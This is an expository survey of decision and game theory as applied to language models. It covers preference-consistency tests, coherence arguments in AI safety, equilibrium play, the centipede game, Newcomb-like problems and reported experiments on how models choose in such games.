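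In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models by fitting utilities to their choices. These utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the models' rankings of outcomes were coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won a competition. A panel of three language models blindly compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

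The models could have done better work, since entries written with an added appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since entries for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. One explanation is that the preferences exist only as answers to questions. Another is that the models were pursuing the assigned goal of writing a good entry, which was the same whatever the prize. Either way, an observer can't use the questionnaire ranking as the standard for judging a model's work.

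### Money pumps

The classic argument for consistency is that an inconsistent agent can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple, which leaves it with what it started with and three pennies poorer.

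This pump fails if the agent knows which trades are coming. The agent can foresee that it would swap a banana for an apple, so accepting the second trade would leave it with an apple. It prefers the cherry to the apple, so it stops after the first trade, having paid a penny for a fruit it likes better. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore considers only cases where the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free. He offers such arguments for each axiom of expected utility theory. Real models may be easier to exploit. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed trades that extract value from language models with intransitive preferences.

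### Must advanced agents maximize utility?

Some writers on AI safety go further and conclude that advanced agents must behave as expected utility maximizers because they will avoid such losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports this step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, but their theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does rule out policies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

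Thornley mainly challenges the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

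A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for its egg, then a slightly damaged egg for the album. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it could accept both and end up with a damaged egg when it could have kept the intact one. But its preferences don't require it to accept both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can't lose in this way. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

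Critics reply that someone offering trades can get an agent to trade across any gap in its preferences, since the agent has no reason to object. That is true of an agent that considers only the current offer, but not of one that follows Thornley's rule. The rule requires memory, because the right choice depends on which options the agent has already refused. The fruit trader's strict preferences form a cycle, so the rule stops the money pump only by making the trader act against one of them. After giving up the apple for a cherry, the trader may not take the banana, because it ranks the banana below the apple, even though it prefers a banana to a cherry. Thornley's objection therefore defeats the claim that agents must have complete preferences, but a good case against cyclic preferences remains.

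Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One can assign utility 1 to the exact history that the agent's behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. By that standard, the fruit trader values trading in circles. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the argument that, because not all behaviour is goal-directed, fitting a utility function to an agent's behaviour cannot show that the agent is goal-directed.

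Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, does not accept such a clean separation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) cautiously argues that an agent that is already somewhat goal-directed will be under some pressure to become more coherent. Training can supply this pressure. If developers reward a trading agent for its final wealth, a version that pays for trades that leave it back where it started will score worse than one that avoids them. This works only for outcomes that training rewards, and developers seldom reward a model for ranking unrelated states of the world consistently. The mixed results on whether larger models are more coherent fit such limited pressure.

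Shah's point also shows that a consistency test can rule out behavior only if it limits in advance what the agent's goals could be. The economists' test assumes that utility depends only on the quantities of goods, and that more is better. If utility could also depend on the day, the fruit buyer would count as consistent, with a taste for pears on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays.

### What a consistency test can show

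Within such limits, a test can prove that an agent made a mistake even if nobody knows its goal. If the fruit buyer likes (2, 1) at least as much as (1, 2), it paid 5 on Monday when 4 would have bought something at least as good. If it prefers (1, 2), it made the same error on Tuesday. So one of the purchases was wasteful however the buyer ranks the bundles, but the test can't show which one.

The test also does not identify the cause of inconsistent choices. The agent may have had no settled preference, changed its mind or misread a price. It may also have used a sensible shortcut, such as the block-stacking method, that makes its choices look inconsistent. Andrews advises testing a model in one fixed role at a time, because there is little reason to expect a model to make the same choices when playing a cautious investor and then a gambler.

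Andrews points out that if an agent passes the test, no further test of the same choices can reject the hypothesis that it maximizes some utility function. New choices can still reject it, as GPT-3.5's choices did when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices. Passing also doesn't show which goal the agent has. An agent told to buy a balanced diet would pass if it spent every point on meat, and only comparing its choices with its instructions would reveal the error.

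## Choosing against other players who are equally well informed

Complete information doesn't include what the other players are about to do, and the best action often depends on that. Game theorists predict those actions by reasoning about the players' incentives, and their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about the players.

### Dominance, best response and Nash equilibrium

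In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Researchers have also given this version to language models. The row player's points come first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 65, 65 | 10, 100 |
| Defect | 100, 10 | 35, 35 |

An action strictly dominates another if it earns more points whatever the other players do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, since it earns 35 points more if the other player cooperates and 25 more if the other defects. Someone who plays once and cares only about their own points should therefore defect, without needing to predict the other's choice. Two such players get 35 points each, although they would have got 65 each by cooperating. The argument depends on the assumption that neither choice is evidence about the other, which is doubtful if the players are copies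 of each other.

Many games have no dominant action. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes each player in such an equilibrium as satisfied with the choice in hindsight. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which the players pick a side for certain, because the loser would always rather have shown the other side. Tossing both coins is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by doing anything else.

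### Backward induction

When players take turns and see all earlier moves, they can solve a finite game by working backward from the end, as with the corridor. They find the best choice at each final decision, replace that decision with the resulting payoffs, and then do the same for the decision before it.

Zermelo's theorem applies to finite two-player games of perfect information that have no chance moves and end in a win, a loss or a draw. In every such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. In Nim, the nim-sum shows which player can win, but nobody knows which case holds for chess. The guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational, so a move that turns a won position into a lost one is a mistake against any opponent.

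This changes when the players' interests partly coincide. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be. In the four-move version below, Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| Move | Player | Payoffs from stopping | Payoffs from going on, if the next player stops |
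|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | Bob | 2, 4 | 5, 3 (the game ends) |

At move 4, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so he stops. Ann therefore expects 2 if she goes on at move 3, so she stops and gets 3. Bob then expects 1 if he goes on at move 2, so he stops and gets 2. Ann therefore expects 0 if she goes on at move 1, so she stops and gets 1. Both would be better off if the game reached move 3, wherever it ended after that, but at every move the player to move expects one point more from stopping than from going on.

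### What the players must know about each other

Each step of this argument depends on a claim about how a player will think later. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows backward induction. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof itself is not in doubt, and Capretta checked a version of it in the proof assistant Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*.

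*Backward induction in games* (2000) recounts that, since the late 1980s, some critics have called the premises behind backward induction implausible or even incoherent. Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Robert Stalnaker each made a version of the following objection. Ann stops because of what Bob would do at move 2. But Bob gets to move only if Ann has gone on, which the theorem rules out, so her going on would be evidence that the theorem's assumption was false.

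Suppose Bob then thinks Ann will go on again at move 3 with probability p. Going on is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to him and stopping is worth 2, so he should go on if p is above 1/3. Ann can anticipate this. If she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Bob will go on, then going on at move 1 and stopping at move 3 is worth more than 1 to her. So even if Ann cares only about her own points, she may go on in order to make Bob doubt that she is the player the theorem describes.

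Aumann's theorem assumes that players would choose rationally even at moves they know will never be reached. Stalnaker built a model in which players meet a similar condition and still do not follow backward induction. Joseph Halpern later traced the disagreement to what "if this move were reached" means. Unlike Aumann's framework, Stalnaker's model allows a player who sees a surprising move to revise beliefs about the other player.

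In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) gave a second proof that avoids the issue for this game. It assumes only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose move 3 were the last move that play could reach under this assumption. Bob would then know at move 2 that going on gives him 1 point and stopping gives him 2, so he would stop, and play could not reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out every move after the first.

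Both proofs show that Ann can't go on while rationality is common knowledge, but neither shows that going on would be irrational. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter showed that backward induction requires each player to know that the players will be rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob could therefore regard Ann's first move as a lapse and still trust her to stop at move 3. Whether he should depends on his evidence about Ann, which the rules and payoffs don't provide.

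### How people play the centipede

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs of people take turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pile of money or passing. EconPort, a website for teaching economics, reports that the first player took the money at once in only 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games, and 15% of games with higher stakes.

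McKelvey and Palfrey could explain this without assuming that most players were irrational. If there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist who passes, a selfish player may gain by passing early and taking later. A selfish player can also pass to be mistaken for an altruist (*Engineering & Science*, Caltech's magazine, 1994), so a few real altruists can keep many selfish players passing. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players become more likely to take as the pile grows.

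This can't be the whole explanation, because people frequently failed to reach the equilibrium outcome in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* too. In that experiment the pile had a fixed total, so passing could not make the pair richer, and a preference for fairness also favoured the equilibrium outcome.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six language models the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. In one condition, they told the models that the game would last one round. In another, they told them that after each round the game would continue with probability 0, which describes the same game. The table below gives the percentage of cooperative choices, with results from an earlier experiment on people.

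| Player | "One round" | "Continues with probability 0" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Cooperation alone doesn't show that a model reasoned badly, because it may value the other player's points. Suppose a player values each of them at two-thirds of one of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 65 + 43 = 108 and defecting 100 + 7 = 107. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 77 and defecting 58, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. But such a player would cooperate under either wording, so altruism can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 37.5% to 100%. The mention of continuing may have prompted habits suited to repeated games. The percentages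 imply only about 32 choices per cell, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the names of the moves instead. Three open models from 2024, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. When they had to answer without reasoning, all three cooperated every time. They still cooperated at least 89% of the time when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the rates fell to 52%, 36% and 47%. Much of the cooperation was therefore a response to the original words. The models also cooperated less when asked to reason first, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time.

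Even with neutral labels, the models often failed to play close to an equilibrium. In 48 randomly generated games with two actions per player, Qwen2.5-72B came close in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth.

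Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it did not apply backward induction. The second explanation seems weak for the last round, where defection dominates and a player doesn't need to look ahead to see it. Opus also cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection, which fits a goal of repaying cooperation better than it fits unconditional kindness.

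### When a role competes with the payoffs

A prompt can give the agent a second goal. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. They varied whether the prompt described the role's identity and motives, and whether it gave the payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions. They tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 53 scenarios.

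In 12 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the environment but not for everyone to protect it. With the role descriptions, the models almost never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios, even when they could see all the payoffs. Without the descriptions and with the payoffs shown, Qwen2.5-7B reached one in 65% of 60 runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach one in any condition.

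The measure is strict because all four players must choose their equilibrium actions in the same run. If each independently did so nine times in ten, all four would do so in only 66% of runs. If the activist campaigns, as the role suggests, that alone prevents the selfish outcome. Such an activist has arguably followed instructions, since the prompt included both a description of what the activist cares about and a table of payoffs.

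Removing the role descriptions did not consistently make the models better at pursuing payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, where protecting the environment was the equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B without role descriptions reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when it had to infer the payoffs from a story, but in only 16.6% when it saw the table. These results come from small models, and the researchers did not test whether larger ones behave the same way.

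### Games that call for unpredictability

Some equilibria require a player to randomize, with probabilities that depend on the opponent's payoffs. Foster (2026) tested this in November 2026 with a lopsided version of matching pennies, reported in *Do Language Models Mix?* Payoffs are in multiples of a base prize, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
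| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top half the time, Left and Right are each worth 1.5 to Column. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top is worth 1 + 7q to Row and Bottom is worth 2 − q. These are equal when q = 1/8. In equilibrium, therefore, Row plays Top half the time, and the large prize affects only how often Column plays Left.

Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models all reasoned before choosing. As Row, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people in an earlier experiment. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. All 28 from the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all 20 from Haiku as Column, calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. For example, one Gemma 4 reply included the words "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

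They were not obviously wrong. Against a Column player at equilibrium, Top and Bottom both have an expected payoff of 1.875, so either has zero regret. GPT-6 Luna, as Column, played Left 23.1% of the time, which raises the expected payoff of Top to 2.62 and lowers that of Bottom to 1.77. Top would be a mistake against someone who expects it and always plays Right, because it then yields 1 and Bottom yields 2. A company that deploys many copies of one model gives opponents a chance to learn such habits.

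Foster also gave the models the probabilities with which to choose between two letters. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter. The models did not have to work out the probabilities, so this was a failure to randomize. Access to a random number generator reduced the average error of the three commercial models from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, Haiku and Luna used the generator for most choices, and an opponent could no longer reliably exploit them. The other four models remained exploitable, partly because some often did not use the generator.

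Zheng and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors is a weaker test of equilibrium play. When rock beat scissors, the winner got 4 points and the loser 0. Any other win paid 3 points to the winner and 1 to the loser, and a tie paid 2 each. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, but people and models both chose the three about equally often. That was a reasonable start, because the prompt gave only the order of the payoffs, with a win above a tie and a tie above a loss, and players had to learn the exact amounts from experience.

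The games against simple programs are more revealing. After a loss, one program tended to repeat its move. After a win, it tended to switch to the move that its last move would have beaten. Over 50 rounds, people finished about 25 points ahead of it on average, the models about 16 behind and DeepSeek-R1 about 53 behind. The equilibrium mix would have broken even on average, so people gained by departing from it while the models lost.

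### When equilibrium play is the mistake

An observer can't infer a mistake from a departure from equilibrium without knowing the player's goal and something about the opponent. Foster's prompt listed the earnings but didn't tell the model to maximize them, so a model that chose for other reasons didn't disobey any instruction.

Even a player who wants only points can score lower by following the equilibrium strategy. In one of Affonso's games, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. One of the opponents was tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, backward induction prescribes defecting throughout, which earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 against this program. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns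 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Gemini 3 Pro's typical pattern was close to this, while the equilibrium strategy had a regret of 18.

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) reduced both uncertainties. They generated 50 new card-betting games, so the models could not have memorized the answers, and told the models to maximize their expected chips. Both players knew the rules but not each other's cards, so the information was complete but imperfect. The games were also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was the other's loss. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches, and the researchers solved 27 of the games exactly.

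In the solved games, the five leading models broke even against an equilibrium player, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, added in September 2026, had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. This regret is measured against an equilibrium opponent, so it doesn't penalize a failure to randomize. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, but an opponent who exploited this would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal. The hardest games were too large to solve, so the near-perfect scores may not extend to them.

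In a further experiment, the opponents were fixed programs, and some prompts disclosed the program's whole strategy. The best action was then a best response to that program, whether or not it belonged to an equilibrium. The researchers scored play on five solved games from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. Disclosure raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71 to 1.01 (scores above 1 reflect sampling error), so much of their earlier shortfall had come from not knowing the opponent's strategy. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.53 with and without disclosure. With disclosure, it had the rules, the goal and the opponent's strategy, so an unstated goal or an unpredictable opponent can't explain its losses.

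## Cases where decision theories disagree although nothing is hidden

Two agents can have the same information and the same goal, reason without error, and still choose differently because they follow different theories of choice. A simple case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose the players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They sit in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way. Whatever the copy does, defecting pays $1,000 more. But the copies will almost certainly choose alike, and each gets far more if both cooperate than if both defect.

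### Three quantities to maximize

An agent following evidential, causal or functional decision theory should maximize expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the disagreement between the theories to their different rules for what the agent should suppose when it considers an act. In the table, U is utility, A is the act and x is what the agent has observed.

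| Theory | Quantity to maximize | What varies with the act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[ U given A and x ] | Everything the act is evidence for |
| Causal | E[ U given do(A) and x ] | Only what the act causes |
| Functional | E[ U given do(the agent's program outputs A on input x) ] | Everything that depends on the program's output |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets one variable and updates only what depends on it. Causal decision theory applies it to the agent's physical act, so the copy's choice stays fixed and the agent defects. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory applies it to the output of the agent's program. The copy runs the same program, so its choice changes too, and the agent cooperates. An evidential agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is good evidence that the copy cooperates.

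The evidential and functional theories disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple evidential agent that enjoys smoking still abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because neither the act nor the output of the agent's program affects the lesion. Some evidential theorists reply that the agent's craving already shows whether it has the lesion, so smoking provides no further evidence.

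In the corridor with the key, all three quantities are equal, because the agent's move is connected to the outcome only through its effects.

### A million dollars in plain view

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if she foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always holds $1,000. The agent can't see into the first box. In Gary Drescher's variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the first only if she foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, and the agent sees that the first box is full.

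| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both | Choice | Average winnings of such agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both | $11,000 |
| Causal | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both | $11,000 |
| Functional | $990,010 | $11,000 | One | $990,010 |

The evidential and causal agents treat the money they see as fixed. The functional agent, while looking at a full box, compares the two outputs its program could give on seeing one. If the program outputs "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time, and the agent takes the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where it finds the box empty. The expected payoff is $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. If the program outputs "both", the predictor fills the box only by mistake, 1% of the time. The agent then gets $1,001,000, and it gets $1,000 the rest of the time, so the expected payoff is $10,010 + $990 = $11,000.

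Advocates of the same theory can disagree about this case. Causal decision theorists can accept that an agent with advance notice should bind itself to take one box. Some, such as James Joyce, hold that it is still rational to take both when the agent chooses. Evidential theorists differ over whether the agent should update on what it sees. An updateless evidential theorist evaluates plans by the probabilities before looking, and so takes one box.

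An ordinary evidential agent wins less money when it has full information. When the box is opaque, it takes one box and wins an average of $990,000, but when the box is transparent, its average falls to $11,000. It would therefore pay to avoid seeing what is in the box.

Regret, as measured in the corridor, holds the situation fixed while the act varies. By that measure, taking one box has a regret of $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison, likening it to imagining that a working calculator gives a wrong answer to a sum while the sum stays the same. They also point out that the problem has the same structure as one in which many people share functional decision theory's intuition that the agent should pay. In that problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift only if she foresees that the passenger will pay her $1,000 in town. The passenger gains nothing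 by paying once in town, but people who wouldn't pay rarely get there.

### The bomb in the left box

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case where following the theory is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise kept it empty. In a note, she explains that she put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later bargain.

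Causal and evidential agents pay the $100 and live. The functional agent considers what would happen if its program output "left" on seeing the bomb. The simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. The risk of death under this policy is one in a trillion trillion. Unless the agent values its life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars, the policy has the higher expected value, so the agent takes the left box even though it can see the bomb inside.

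MacAskill argues that this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. By this principle, the walker who knew it would stay dry should leave the umbrella at home. An agent that follows functional decision theory also violates the principle in the transparent Newcomb problem, but gives up only $1,000 there.

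A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it isn't. Functional decision theory then gives the sensible answer. It recommends the fatal choice, taking the left box with the bomb inside, only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

### Judging the policy or the act

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of embedded agents, replied to MacAskill that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone reads the note. Agents that take the left box do better in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. On this view, the unlucky agent resembles a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler can't withdraw the stake after the dice land, whereas the agent can still take the right box. Demski therefore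 needs to explain why the earlier probabilities should still govern the choice after the agent reads the note.

MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are a poor guide in ordinary cases. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy was always to eat whichever sandwich one turned out to like. Following the policy differs from choosing the best act only in special cases, such as when someone else's behaviour depends on the policy.

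*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that involves such dependence without an exotic predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob wants to be accurate and knows how Alice reasons. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it under a policy of always hiding. But if she shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding costs 25. The better policy requires Alice to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card, even if she plays only once.

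MacAskill's broader answer is to evaluate acts and agents separately. A causal decision theorist can hold that taking the right box is the rational act, even if it would have been better to be the kind of agent that takes the left. Which kind of agent is better depends on the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a demon who fills a box only for agents that would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, so one-boxers lose. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair, because a fair problem should reward only behaviour in the problem at hand, but they have no precise definition of fairness. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly criticises many theorists in the debate over Newcomb's problem for arguing over the best theory without specifying how to measure performance.

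The disagreement is narrower for someone designing an agent. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would also install a program that takes the left box, because installing it causes the predictor to leave out the bomb. The theories still disagree about whether the program acts rationally when it later takes that box. MacAskill doubts that the best program for a real machine would follow any of the three theories exactly, since which program is best depends on the machine's environment and computing resources.

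Functional decision theory also needs an account of which processes depend on the agent's program. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two compute the same function depends on what the minus sign means in the foreign country. A predictor might also base her prediction on the agent's nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both. She wouldn't be running anything like the agent's program, so functional decision theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out what depends on the agent's program is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

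### Five dollars or ten

An agent can run into a related difficulty with no predictor at all. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows the complete program of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes, and it knows its own program:

1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y".
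2. If the search finds one with x greater than y, take five.
3. Otherwise, take ten.

Given enough time to search, the agent takes five, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take ten. Let S be the statement "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0". Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take five, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take ten. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this about itself.

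By Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five. It has made no logical error and has no false beliefs, but it wrongly treats "if I take ten, I get 0" as a forecast of what would happen if it took ten. The statement is true only because the agent won't take ten.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

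### Repairs and their limits

One repair is to have the agent look for the shortest proofs about each action and take the better action. This works in this simple world because the proof that taking ten dollars pays ten dollars is very short. But if we replace the world's program with a more complicated one that behaves identically, that proof gets longer, while the misleading proof does not have to.

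Another approach is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this can fail when an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 medical check. An evidential agent that expects to take the $1 will treat taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck, for a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1, as it expected. Causal and functional agents ignore this correlation and take the $100.

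An agent can also learn the results of its actions by trying each one occasionally and unpredictably. But an action may have different results as a rare experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a standing intention to steal.

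*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which an agent that proves it will take a certain action takes a different one. For example, if it proves that it will take five, it takes ten. A proof of S then no longer ensures that the agent takes five, so the circular argument fails. The rule still doesn't specify how a copy or a predictor would have behaved if the agent had chosen differently.

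People easily take the ten dollars, but attempts to write down the reasoning they use keep producing agents that don't. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with this puzzle rather than with the risk that intelligent machines will turn down the money.

### Which mistakes count under every theory

| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
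| Newcomb, opaque box | One box | Both | One box |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes | Both | Both | One box |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Left |
| Five or ten dollars | Ten | Ten | Ten |

The table uses the standard version of each theory. In the first four problems, an observer can't call the agent's choice an error without adopting a theory. Taking five dollars instead of ten is an error under all three theories, but an evidential agent that is already certain it will take five can't use its theory to correct the choice, because the value of taking ten is undefined. In that case, the agent's mistake is its initial certainty.

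Wrong moves in the corridor, the mazes and Nim are also errors under every theory, because nothing there depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent. It is likewise an error under every theory for an agent to misapply the theory it follows, for instance if a causal agent defects only because it misread the payoffs.

### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

The benchmark DTBench makes a similar separation. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its 537 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answer. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2024, found that more capable models leaned further towards evidential decision theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic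 later found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

One-boxing alone doesn't distinguish the evidential theory from the functional one. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested seven leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all of them took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the lesion problem ("thirder" refers to an unrelated puzzle about probability). That combination fits functional decision theory, but it also fits an evidential theory on which the craving already reveals the lesion. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked models directly which theory is correct, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred the functional theory in 100 of 100 samples.

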